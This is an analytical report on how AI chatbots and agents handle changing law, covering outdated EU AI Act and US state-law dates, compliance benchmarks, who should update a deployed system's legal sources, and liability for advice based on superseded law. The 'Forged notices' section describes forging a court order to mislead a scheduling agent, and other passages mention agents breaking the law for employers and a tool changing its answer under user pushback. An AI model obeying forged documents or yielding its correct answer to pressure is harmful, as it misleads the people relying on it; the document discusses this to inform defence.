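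The new EU dates come from the official text on EUR-Lex, and the original dates come from SpringLex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*. For Colorado, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed in *A view from DC* on 20 November that the replacement would start on 1 January and that the old act had never been implemented.

The European Commission began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), but headlines about a delay to the Act may lead a model to treat all of it as postponed. Since 2 August, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have needed labels. Providers of generative systems already on the market had four more months to add machine-readable marks to their output, an extension that has just ended.

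Enforcement of some rules still varies by country. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that, in practice, national enforcement can start only once a member state has set up its supervisory authority.

The row on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, is unusual because older information gives the right answer. The 2024 act had already set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine their providers, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A model trained on the 2024 text but on nothing about the omnibus could therefore answer correctly if it also had today's date. It might do better than a model whose training data mentioned the omnibus without giving its details.

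Colorado is a useful test because the start date of its AI law has changed twice. A model that gives 1 February 2026 was probably trained on little text from after the summer of 2025, while one that gives 30 June 2026 is not accounting for the old act's replacement. Correcting the date would not be enough. The old act imposed duties on developers to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift in focus from the technology to the outcomes it produces.

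California's SB 1047 and SB 53 are also easy to confuse. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and to hire outside auditors. SB 53, which became law, instead requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A model that has learned a lot about SB 1047 may attribute its requirements to SB 53.

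### What the published tests measure

Few researchers have tested what chatbots know about AI regulation. The tests below all concern the EU act, and no one appears to have published a test of the American measures in the table.

The most detailed study is *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* by Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026). They wrote 110 open-ended questions, each with up to five points that a correct answer had to cover, and used them to compare five assistants built for the task with three general-purpose systems. GPT-5.4 marked the answers, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 of the judgments sampled.

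The test had an easy mode and a hard mode. In the hard mode, a long conversation came before the question, and a simulated user then told the system that its answer might be wrong. The table shows the percentage of questions on which a system covered every required point.

| System | Type | Easy mode | Hard mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | Purpose-built | 90.3 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval | General | 89.4 | 89.1 |
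| GPT-5.5 with web search | General | 89.1 | 84.8 |
| Pharos Labs | Purpose-built | 89.1 | 86.4 |
| Antifragile AI | Purpose-built | 81.2 | 80.0 |
| Anonymous company | Purpose-built | 80.6 | 85.2 |
| Search-integrated model from early 2025 | General | 70.9 | 76.7 |
| Anonymous university lab | Purpose-built | 62.7 | 61.8 |

In the easy mode, the top four systems were only about one question apart, so specialist development did not clearly improve correctness. Pharos Labs won the challenge overall because the ranking also rewarded speed, short answers and well-chosen citations. The judge found the wording suitable in 99.2% of cases, so tone did not help distinguish good answers from bad ones.

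Some of the lost marks are debatable. The question systems failed most often was whether software that removes duplicate records for a use on the high-risk list is itself high-risk. The answer key required a clear "no", and most systems lost marks for replying "not necessarily". But under the act, software for a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, so the cautious answer is arguably better. Virgolin and colleagues accept that this criterion may partly reflect the question writer's preference.

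The test can't measure how often models give outdated answers. All three general-purpose systems could look things up. The law also changed during testing, which continued until about mid-August, but the answer key uses the law as of 1 May 2026, before the omnibus.

One question, about an industrial robot with an AI safety module, already looks out of date. The answer key requires a citation to the AI Act's own rules on conformity assessment, but the omnibus moved machinery to a part of the act where only a few articles apply, so those rules no longer cover the robot directly. A system that gave the current answer would probably lose marks. The Commission's original proposal didn't amend the machinery regulation, so a model that had learned only the proposal could easily miss this change.

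*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 online tools that help companies work out their duties under the act. It excluded any tool based on an early draft of the act. One of the 12 was a customised version of ChatGPT. Given the same prompt, it classified an AI system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and, correctly, as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, it changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected.

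As of December 2026, a company has to stop using a prohibited system immediately, but has another year before the main duties for a high-risk system begin. Even this study, from September 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the act's remaining obligations, although in July the omnibus had postponed the large group of high-risk duties.

Two other tests measure how well models apply the act, though a model could do well on both without knowing that a deadline had moved. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten models judged whether descriptions of invented AI systems complied with the act. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the legal experts, with a rank correlation of 0.856, where 1 means an identical ranking. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026), a retrieval system scored 0.87 at identifying prohibited uses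 and 0.85 at identifying high-risk ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

### Consequences for compliance staff

Suppose a German company sells software that ranks job applicants and also runs a photo-editing app. In December 2026, its compliance officer asks a chatbot with no search tool which parts of the AI Act already apply. If the chatbot's training data ends before the omnibus, its answer will probably give August as the start date for the high-risk duties and omit the new ban on generating sexual images without consent.

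The first error could lead the company to spend money on compliance a year early. The second is more serious if the app can produce such images, because violating the act's bans carries its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The officer therefore needs to check for new duties as well as postponed ones.

A model that knows the new date may still get a company's obligations wrong, because Article 111 contains a transitional rule. A company may keep selling a high-risk system after the deadline without meeting the new requirements if it sold at least one unit of the same type and model before the deadline and has not significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A search tool that retrieved only the article on start dates would miss these rules, just as a search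 can find the auditor's liability cap but miss its transitional clause. Virgolin and colleagues asked a question about systems already on the market, and in 36 of the 48 judgments on it, the answer was missing at least one required point.

The content of some duties has changed even though their dates have not. Providers and deployers once had to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, and the omnibus adds that they need not guarantee any particular level. A training programme based on a chatbot's summary of the old article may go further than the law requires.

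The detailed rules for Colorado's statute are not yet final. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that the final rules will appear only shortly before the law takes effect on 1 January. State officials have said they will focus on egregious and intentional violations at first, but Crenshaw notes that this does not bind them. A compliance officer who asks a chatbot about the rules needs to know whether it is describing the October draft or the final version.

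Users can quickly check whether a tool is up to date by asking it for the number of the latest amending act and the date of the text it used. The AI Act's latest amending act is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* quotes a consolidated text whose official identifier ends in 20260727, for 27 July 2026, the day the omnibus took effect. An answer based on an earlier text needs checking. Tao and colleagues recommend that providers of compliance tools keep a versioned database of the law instead of relying on what a model learned in training.

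Answers from a government tool need the same check. RTR, Austria's telecoms regulator, runs a public chatbot on the AI Act that retrieves documents before answering, but RTR's *AI Act Chatbot* describes the answers as initial assistance with no legal consequences.

### Questions about a model's own developer

Users also ask chatbots which laws apply to the companies that made them. The answers are especially likely to be out of date, because legislatures are still writing the first such laws and a developer may sell a model for a year or more after its training cutoff.

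A model trained before September 2025 would probably say that no American law requires its developer to publish a safety framework. If the model came from a large developer covered by SB 53, that answer has been wrong since 1 January 2026. The mistake could do harm if the person asking works for the developer, because SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. An employee who is told that no such law exists may decide not to report a risk.

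This error is easier to prevent than most, because the list of laws is short and the developer's lawyers already track it. The developer could put a dated summary in the system prompt, with links to the official texts so that users don't have to rely on a company's account of its own duties. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests a broader approach, in which AI systems in general consult a regularly updated legal database for each jurisdiction. For questions about the developer, the database would need to distinguish bills, enacted laws and laws already in effect, since on 5 December 2026 the RAISE Act is enacted but not yet in effect.

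## Who decides which law a deployed system follows

A developer who adds a dated list of laws to a system prompt helps decide which law the model follows. Legislatures and courts make the law, but a deployed system applies a new rule only after someone gives it the text or enables it to look the text up. Several parties can do this, and no one has settled which of them should.

### From parliament to the user

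Suppose a German tenants' association offers a chatbot built on a commercial model. On 3 January 2025, a tenant in Munich asks whether she can object to her landlord's notice by email.

Parliament has changed section 574b, so since 1 January a tenant has been able to send an email instead of a signed letter. The developer trained the model on text that mostly says "in writing" and wrote general rules on how the model should treat the law. The association, as deployer, wrote the chatbot's instructions and chose its legal database. If the association last loaded the Civil Code in December, the chatbot will tell the tenant to send a signed letter. The tenant supplies the place and the date. If she is asking about an email she sent in December but doesn't say so, the chatbot will give the wrong answer even with a current database. Only parliament could change the rule, but any of the others can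 keep her from learning of the change.

Kolt and colleagues list choices that someone must make before a system can follow the law, such as which areas of law count, how to interpret them and how certain compliance must be. The relevant jurisdiction could be where the system operates, where its servers are, or where the developer, deployer, user or affected people are. Kolt and colleagues also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make that choice, but they don't answer.

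Developers' published rules do little to settle which law a deployed system follows. According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, requires them to comply with applicable laws and ranks rules in a "chain of command". Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. The 2023 version included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service. The January 2026 version no longer draws on such texts and is meant to give more guidance on conflicts between values. A general duty to comply with the law does not specify who tells the model that a law has changed, how soon, or what the model should do if its training conflicts with its database.

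Outsiders can't easily find out how developers handle these questions. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose a right to see the specifications and system prompts that companies actually use, with trade secrets removed if necessary. They also propose more openness about choices such as jurisdiction.

### A target that updates itself

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for order them to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for their employer.

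O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a developer's own ethical rules largely because they consider it more legitimate. In early 2024, Google tried to make the output of its Gemini image generator more diverse, and the generator produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers of 1943. Critics accused AI companies of building their employees' politics into their products. O'Keefe and colleagues think elected legislatures have a better claim than a company's staff to set limits on everyone's AI. People also agree more about where to find the law than about ethics, and courts can settle disputes over what the law means.

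Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to follow the law in general by finding the applicable rules, tracking changes and consulting lawyers in hard cases. Kolt and colleagues, who include O'Keefe, conclude that when AI is aligned to law, the target updates "automatically" as legislatures amend laws or courts reinterpret them. A company's list of values, by contrast, changes only when the company revises it.

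Kolt and colleagues rightly put "automatically" in quotation marks. They accept that it is technically challenging to build systems that can absorb frequent legal changes, and that people must keep updating the legal resources and tests behind them. The association's chatbot became wrong on 1 January 2025 because the right answer to the tenant's question changed and nobody updated the chatbot.

Someone also has to choose which laws the system must follow. In the 2022 posts that introduced law-following AI, starting with *Law-Following AI 1*, systems would comply with "some defined set" of rules, not with all laws. The 2025 article gives priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, and leaves the full list open. If a legislature creates a new offence, someone outside the legislature may have to decide whether to add it to the list.

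Automatic updating could also make laws stricter in practice than lawmakers intended. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses rules that officials rarely enforce, including parts of European data protection law. If millions of agents began to obey such a rule on the day it took effect, it would restrict people far more than a similar rule for humans, even one with the same wording. The workshop's participants doubted that agents should obey every law perfectly, but someone would then have to decide how much disobedience to allow.

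### What "the law as amended" delegates

Legislatures face a similar choice when they adopt rules that another body wrote. A static reference adopts the text as it stood on a fixed date, while a dynamic reference also adopts later amendments. Some American states, for example, tie their income tax to the federal tax code as of a fixed date, and others tie it to the code as Congress changes it. With a dynamic reference, Congress can change what residents owe their state without any vote in the state legislature.

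The legal scholar Michael Dorf analysed this technique in *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (2008). It can save work and produce better rules, but it delegates lawmaking power to whoever can amend the text. The harder it is to withdraw the reference, legally or in practice, the closer the arrangement comes to giving up sovereignty, and a democracy that does this loses some of its self-government.

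A model that answers from memory works like a static reference, whatever its developer's rules say. If a developer tells it to follow the law but gives it no database, it follows the law as its training data described it. The principles that Anthropic based on Apple's terms of service were static too, because they would not have changed if Apple had later revised its terms. Connecting a model to a current database makes the reference dynamic.

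An instruction to follow "the law as amended" gives legislatures and courts the power to change what the system does, as those who argue from legitimacy intend. But it also gives power to the people who maintain the legal database, because they tell the system what legislatures and courts have done. If an editor enters the wrong start date for an amendment, every connected system may follow the wrong rule, even though parliament did not set that date and nobody elected the editor.

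Dorf's point about withdrawal also applies to the database. A developer can in principle disconnect an unreliable source, but a company that uses it to make thousands of automated decisions a day may have no good replacement.

### Who should have the power to update

Developers know their models best, and they can test a change before releasing it to every user at once. But no developer can follow every amendment in every country where people use its model, and retraining is too slow to keep up. The argument from legitimacy also counts against developers. If a company's staff should not choose the values that limit everyone's AI, it is hard to see why they should choose which amendments it follows.

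A deployer usually knows where its system operates and what it does. It can change an instruction or load a new text on the day a law takes effect, and it may already employ lawyers who follow the field. The main problem is that it may benefit from leaving the system out of date. A company that manages flats for landlords would gain if its chatbot went on telling tenants that an emailed objection is invalid. The company could let this happen by putting off a database update, without ordering the chatbot to break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some demand for agents that cut corners for their users, and an out-of-date database would be an easy way to get one.

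A public registry has the strongest claim to be the authority on current law, because it belongs to the state that made the law. But official data are still incomplete, especially in Germany, and even Britain's official site can take weeks to record a change. A registry that lists only statutes would also have missed the injunctions that decided whether schools in Plano and Comal could display the Ten Commandments.

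A single registry would concentrate power too. O'Keefe and colleagues have a similar worry about courts, where one trial judge could change the interpretation of the law for every law-following agent in the country. They suggest first sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country, modelled on the three-judge panels that hear some American election cases. A mistake in a central registry, or a successful attack on it, would spread just as widely and could take effect before any judge had seen it.

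Letting the model decide for itself is the fastest option and needs no editor. It works worst when the model doesn't know the law has changed. Models in that situation have usually applied the old rule with confidence. A model that knows of a change may still interpret it eccentrically. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that agents acting on radically unorthodox conclusions could threaten the stability of the legal order.

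They find it more appealing for an agent to predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude improper ways of winning, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon. It would also be little help with the many rules for the executive branch that courts are unlikely to consider.

Prediction is an even riskier way to keep up with legal change, because an agent might act on a ruling before a court has made it. Like the school officials in Plano, the agent would have to obey an injunction until a court lifted it. It should therefore use predictions to interpret unclear law, but not to treat a binding order or precedent as no longer in force.

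*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) raises the concern that AI agents will increasingly help to write, interpret and enforce the law, including the rules that govern them. If one widely used model also decided when those rules had changed, its interpretation could become normal practice before any legislature or court had considered it.

It would be safer to divide the work among registries, deployers, developers and the model. Public registries could publish each law's text and dates, along with any court orders that affect it. Deployers could connect their systems to the right registries and state where the systems operate, but developers could prevent deployers from setting the systems to ignore laws that protect other people. The model would apply the text it receives and report apparent errors or conflicts, but it would not adopt a legal change on its own authority. In countries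 without a good registry, deployers would have to rely on commercial databases and lawyers, and they should record which source they used and when they last checked it.

### Conflicting jurisdictions

Suppose a resident of Strasbourg asks a German company's gardening chatbot for help growing three cannabis plants at home. The servers are in Germany, where the law allows adults to grow three plants, but the plants would be in France, where growing them is illegal. A system that followed the law where its servers are would give the wrong answer. One that relied on the user's internet address could also be wrong, because people travel and can disguise their location.

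In this case, it is sensible to apply the law of the place where the plants will be grown, since French police could prosecute the grower wherever the servers are. The chatbot can ask where that will be. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving the system a legal database for each jurisdiction and instructions on how to choose between them. It could also draw on contracts that name the applicable jurisdiction, but they note that the location of third parties and the type of decision can complicate the choice.

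Following the strictest law everywhere would let one country's legislature restrict users in all the others. A grower in Berlin, for example, would lose lawful advice because of a French ban. This approach also fails when one law requires what another forbids, such as when one country orders a company to hand over records and another prohibits the transfer. An agent can't resolve such a conflict by being careful, so it should stop before it acts and tell a person which two duties conflict.

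Users also need some control over the date and place, because they often know facts that the deployer doesn't. If a user says that an event took place in Berlin in May 2024, the system can accept that factual claim for general advice and check it before taking a consequential action. But the user has no authority to decide what German law was that month.

### Unjust and unlawful laws

A dynamic reference includes bad amendments as well as good ones. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it. A system that refused to apply any law it considered unfair would undermine the equal application of the law and make its developer's values the final authority again.

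International human rights law could set a limit by giving a system a publicly agreed reason to refuse. Applying it would still take judgement, because governments and courts disagree about what those rights require. A narrow exception for extreme and obvious wrongs is easier to defend than a general power to choose between laws.

The argument from legitimacy also depends on how a law was made. O'Keefe and colleagues apply the argument to republics, where elected representatives pass laws and independent courts review them. If a government dissolved parliament and ruled by decree, the official gazette might print the decrees in the usual format, and a program that checked only the gazette would accept them as amendments.

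Ordinary officials generally treat a properly published statute as valid until a court rules otherwise, and this is a reasonable starting point for AI agents too. But it works poorly when an agent is ordered to arrest the judges who would make that ruling. *Law-Following AI* cites a suggestion from the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* that military AI systems could be trained to stay out of a genuine constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. This would work only if there were still enough human soldiers to handle the crisis.

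In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, which makes it harder to settle which law its AI agents should follow. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require agents that sometimes refuse to follow those interpretations, but leave the answer to later research. Control over updates also matters, because a president who could edit the agents' legal database could change what they treat as law instead of ordering them to break the law.

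### Forged notices and late updates

Criminals, or a party to a lawsuit, could also try to mislead a system about which law is in force. Suppose someone had emailed Comal's scheduling agent a document in mid-May 2026 that looked like an appeals court order ending the injunction. If the agent had treated it as genuine, it would have put up the posters while the injunction was still in force. The danger is realistic because models shown altered EU acts usually gave the answers the forgers wanted, even with a warning in the prompt.

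An agent should treat a legal document that arrives by email, in a chat or on a web page as an unverified claim, and check it against the court's docket or the official gazette before acting. A digital signature can show who published a text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is legally valid, has taken effect or covers the case.

Such checks must not make a system ignore real changes. A tenant who pastes the new section 574b into a chat may have a more recent text than the association's database. The chatbot could answer that the email is valid if the pasted text is in force, then try to confirm that it is. This is usually enough for advice, but an agent about to send a legal notice or stop a payment should confirm the text first.

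Even honest and competent editors need time to update a system. If an agency makes 2,000 automated decisions a day and updates its system 30 days after a law takes effect, it will make 60,000 decisions under the old rule. Kolt and colleagues list speed and cost among the criteria for choosing how to update a system, and note that retraining can cost far more than changing a system prompt or a filter. A deployer could therefore add a dated instruction on the day the law takes effect and correct the database as soon as the new text is available.

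Much of the delay is avoidable. The German gazette published the change to section 574b about two months before it took effect, which gave the tenants' association time to prepare the new text, test the chatbot and schedule the update for 1 January. The association could not have prepared this way for a court order with immediate effect. A system that makes binding decisions therefore needs a way for a responsible person to suspend part of its work on the same day.

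The start date in a statute is a fairer guide to when a system should adopt a change than the system's general level of caution. A cautious system might adopt new restrictions at once and new permissions only after a review, but a permission for one person is often a restriction on another. For example, the change to section 574b let tenants send their objections by email, which also took away a landlord's reason to reject them. Delaying that change would have favoured landlords.

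### When an agency changes its model

When a government agency uses a commercial model to decide claims, the supplier can change the rule the agency applies in practice. If the supplier releases a new version that approves fewer people, the rule becomes stricter even though neither the legislature nor the agency has amended anything. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

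*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that a "material model change" should trigger a public procedure. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires American agencies to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain the final version. Doing this for every small software update would make AI systems almost impossible to maintain, but exempting all updates would let agencies change their rules without telling anyone.

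Caputo would judge whether a change is material by four kinds of effect:

| Effect | Example in a disability benefits system |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | The approval rate falls from 62% to 55% |
| Reasoning | The model now relies on medical evidence instead of work history |
| Population | Overall accuracy improves, but decisions for one ethnic group get worse |
| Architecture | The agency replaces the model with one of a different design |

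The figures in the first row are invented. Caputo wants agencies to set a threshold for changes in outcomes before an update, so that they can't decide afterward that the change was too small to matter. A change in reasoning can matter even if the approval rate stays the same, because claimants need to know what evidence to send. An agency could test for many of these effects by running the old and new versions on the same past cases.

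After a material change, the agency would have to give notice, explain the expected effects and update a file that Caputo calls the Model and System Dossier. This file would cover the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and responsible officials, and be part of the record that courts review. The agency would enter smaller changes only in the file's change log. If a supplier claimed the details were trade secrets, a court could let the challengers' experts examine them in confidence.

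How much procedure Caputo wants is less clear. The article describes these duties as lighter than full notice and comment. It also argues that an agency amends its rule when a model change alters the operative standard, so the act's existing procedure for amendments should apply. This second claim answers the objection that courts may not demand more procedure than the act requires, as the Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). But for many binding rules, the existing procedure is notice and comment. The two positions are consistent only if courts distinguish model changes that amend a rule from significant changes that leave it intact.

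The proposal also responds only to changes in the model. If Congress changes the conditions for a benefit and the agency leaves its model alone, nothing triggers a response, although every decision may now be wrong. The monitoring plan in the dossier might reveal the problem, but only if someone compares the system's decisions with the new statute as well as with the system's past performance. Agencies could close this gap by also requiring a review of each affected system whenever a relevant law changes, to be finished before the new law takes effect.

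An update that only carries out such an amendment may change many outcomes at once and so count as material under Caputo's test. A long public consultation would then keep the old rule in use after Congress had replaced it. For these updates, the agency would do better to publish its test results, apply the new rule on time, and invite comments on any choices the statute left to it.

If an agency skips the required steps, a court could set aside the decisions its system made or send the matter back for correction. Caputo warns that setting aside every decision could leave millions of people waiting for new ones, including many people the flaw never affected. Sending the matter back may be enough for a procedural fault, but a court may have to set aside the decisions if the system has systematically denied benefits to people who were entitled to them.

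## Who is liable for advice based on superseded law

On 24 March 2023, Florida cut the time limit for negligence suits from four years to two, but only for claims that arose after that date. Suppose a delivery van hits a cyclist in Tampa on 9 April 2024. In January 2026 she asks a chatbot how long she has to sue, and it gives the old limit of four years. She files on 1 June 2026, more than seven weeks late, and the court dismisses a claim worth $200,000.

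Four years would have been the right answer for a crash on 20 March 2023, so a chatbot that always answered "two years" would have misled someone else. Whether anyone has to compensate the cyclist depends largely on whether she got the answer from a lawyer who had used the chatbot, a business that offered it to customers, or the company that built it.

### A lawyer who relied on the chatbot

A claim against a lawyer would be the easiest to win. Lawyers owe their clients competent work, and missing a deadline set by a published statute is a standard ground for malpractice. Relying on a chatbot for the date is no better an excuse than relying on an old textbook. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), a Minnesota lawyer told a woman at a single meeting that she and her husband had no medical malpractice case, and did not mention the two-year deadline for filing one. The state's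 supreme court upheld an award of about $650,000, although the couple had never formally hired him.

The cyclist would also have to prove that she would have won her claim against the van's owner. American lawyers call this the "case within a case". If a jury thinks she would probably have won, she normally recovers the full $200,000. English courts usually award the value of the lost chance instead, so a 60% chance of winning would bring her the equivalent of $120,000.

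Professional discipline and court sanctions are separate from malpractice, and neither requires a client to have lost money. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applies the existing duties of competence, supervision and candour to generative AI. Under the opinion, which is advisory, lawyers should correct misstatements of law and add missing controlling authority before filing. National Law Review's *New ABA Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* discusses the opinion's likely effect on malpractice claims. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a reasonable inquiry into whether a filing is supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer may therefore argue that a court should revive an overruled case, but may not present the case as current law without checking whether it still is.

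Courts disciplined lawyers over real but outdated law long before chatbots. In *In re Thonert* (2000), Indiana's supreme court publicly reprimanded a lawyer for making an argument without disclosing that the court had rejected it a year earlier. He knew about that ruling because he had represented the losing side. The candour rule covers adverse authority that a lawyer knows about, so a lawyer misled by a chatbot is more likely to have breached the duty of competence. A federal judge in Chicago applied that standard in *Gosnell v. Rentokil* (1997), calling it inexcusable for lawyers not to routinely check their cases in a citator.

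Neither case involves AI. No published decision appears to punish a lawyer solely for relying on a real but overruled authority supplied by an AI tool. But Demir reports that a public database of AI errors in court lists 933 matters in which someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. Although that category is broader than outdated law, it shows that courts already look beyond invented cases.

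Swidey argues that overruled citations carry more malpractice risk than invented ones because they are harder to notice. This is plausible for advice that nobody outside the firm reads. But in litigation, an opponent with a citator will often find the overruled citation before the client loses the case because of it.

### New verification rules in 2026

Most of the new rules on AI in court are aimed at invented cases, and their wording fits outdated law less well.

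California's SB 574 comes closest to covering advice based on superseded law. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), lawyers must take reasonable steps to verify AI output, including case and statutory citations, and correct errors in any output they use. They must personally verify every citation in a court filing, whether or not AI supplied it, and tell the court when they have used generative AI. The statute doesn't define verification, but Holland & Knight, a law firm quoted in Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (2026), thinks it may include confirming that an authority "remains good law".

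SB 574 also contains an apparent drafting error. California's sanctions statute has long protected clients from fines for their lawyers' baseless legal arguments, and it identifies the rule on those arguments by paragraph number. The act moves that rule and gives its number to the new citation rule, but doesn't update the reference. Read literally, the amended statute will protect clients from fines for unverified citations, but no longer from fines for baseless arguments.

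The State Bar of California has separately proposed changes to its ethics rules. Its *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists "outdated" authorities among the problems that prompted the changes, but the proposed comment on candour mentions only authorities that are fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. A second round of public comment closed on 6 August, and the California Supreme Court must approve the amendments before they become binding.

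Texas is considering a rule under which anyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, confirms that they have verified its accuracy. An official comment in the Supreme Court of Texas's *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) excludes disputes over the "persuasive force of existing authorities". A lawyer might use this to defend a citation to an overruled case, but the defence looks weak if the overruling was explicit, since the filing then misstates the law. The court expected the rule to take effect on 1 October, but its list of orders (Supreme Court of Texas, 2026) shows no final approval by 22 September, and Demir still described the rule as a proposal in October.

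Other institutions have moved faster. In November the federal appeals court for six western states introduced a rule requiring human review of filings that use AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include a guideline on verifying AI-assisted work. Florida's new court rules require lawyers and people who represent themselves to certify that what they cite exists and is accurate, or face sanctions (LaGrone, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*).

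California's duty to verify AI output would cover the mistake in the cyclist's case, which was a wrong date in a lawyer's diary. A narrower rule about citations in filings would not have protected the cyclist.

### A business that offered the chatbot

Suppose instead that a legal information website runs the chatbot on a commercial model. The cyclist could sue the website for negligent misrepresentation, that is, for carelessly giving her false information that she reasonably relied on.

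The best-known precedent is a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt could have found the right rule through a link in the answer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another, and awarded Moffatt about $650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

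The Air Canada decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also concerned the airline's own fares, which customers expect the airline to know. A claim against a florist whose chatbot gave outdated advice about limitation periods would be much weaker. A website that advertises up-to-date legal answers is closer to Air Canada's position, because it invites people to rely on it for that information.

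Florida courts would also examine the cyclist's own conduct. In *Gilchrist Timber v. ITT Rayonier* (1997), the state's supreme court allowed juries to reduce damages for negligent misrepresentation if the recipient should have investigated further. The 2023 act that shortened her deadline added a stricter rule, under which a claimant who is more than half to blame generally recovers nothing. She would get $120,000 if a jury put 40% of the blame on her, but nothing if it put 55% on her.

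A disclaimer makes it more likely that the user will bear a larger share of the blame. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in Georgia, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because of ChatGPT's general warnings and partly because of its specific warning to the journalist that the lawsuit was filed after its knowledge cutoff. But the journalist had not believed the story, whereas the cyclist acted on what she read.

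A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives her no reason to doubt this particular answer. If the notice said "This answer reflects Florida law as of January 2023", she would know what to check, and the website would probably be better protected. The website would still find it hard to rely on small print that contradicts its advertising.

New York City's chatbot for business owners had the same conflict. The city launched it in October 2023 as a source of trusted information. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal, and refusing vouchers had been illegal for years. Another answer seems more likely to be based on superseded law. The chatbot told the Associated Press that businesses could put their rubbish out in black bags, shortly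 after the city began requiring all of them to use bins.

The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings not to treat its answers as legal advice. In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced plans to shut it down. A business that acted on a wrong answer would have had more trouble recovering its losses than Moffatt did, because New York courts rarely make a city pay for negligent information unless the city owed the recipient a special duty.

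### The company that built the model

If the cyclist used a general chatbot directly, the developer is also the deployer, and she can make the same claim against it for negligent misrepresentation. The developer has better defences than the legal website, because it sells a tool for almost any subject and usually tells users not to treat the tool as a lawyer. Its contract may also limit the claim. OpenAI's American terms of use, for instance, have capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the fees the user paid in the previous year.

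Under product liability, a user harmed by outdated legal advice would not have to prove carelessness, but American courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in a publication as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia could not recover from its publisher. The court considered the encyclopedia different from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. A chatbot that calculates a filing deadline is arguably more like a chart than a book. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot's design to proceed after a teenager's suicide, but distinguished defects in the app from the ideas it expressed.

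Even if the chatbot counts as a product, the cyclist has lost only money, and Florida's economic loss rule bars product liability claims for purely financial harm. A family suing OpenAI in California does not face this obstacle because their case concerns a death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her medication.

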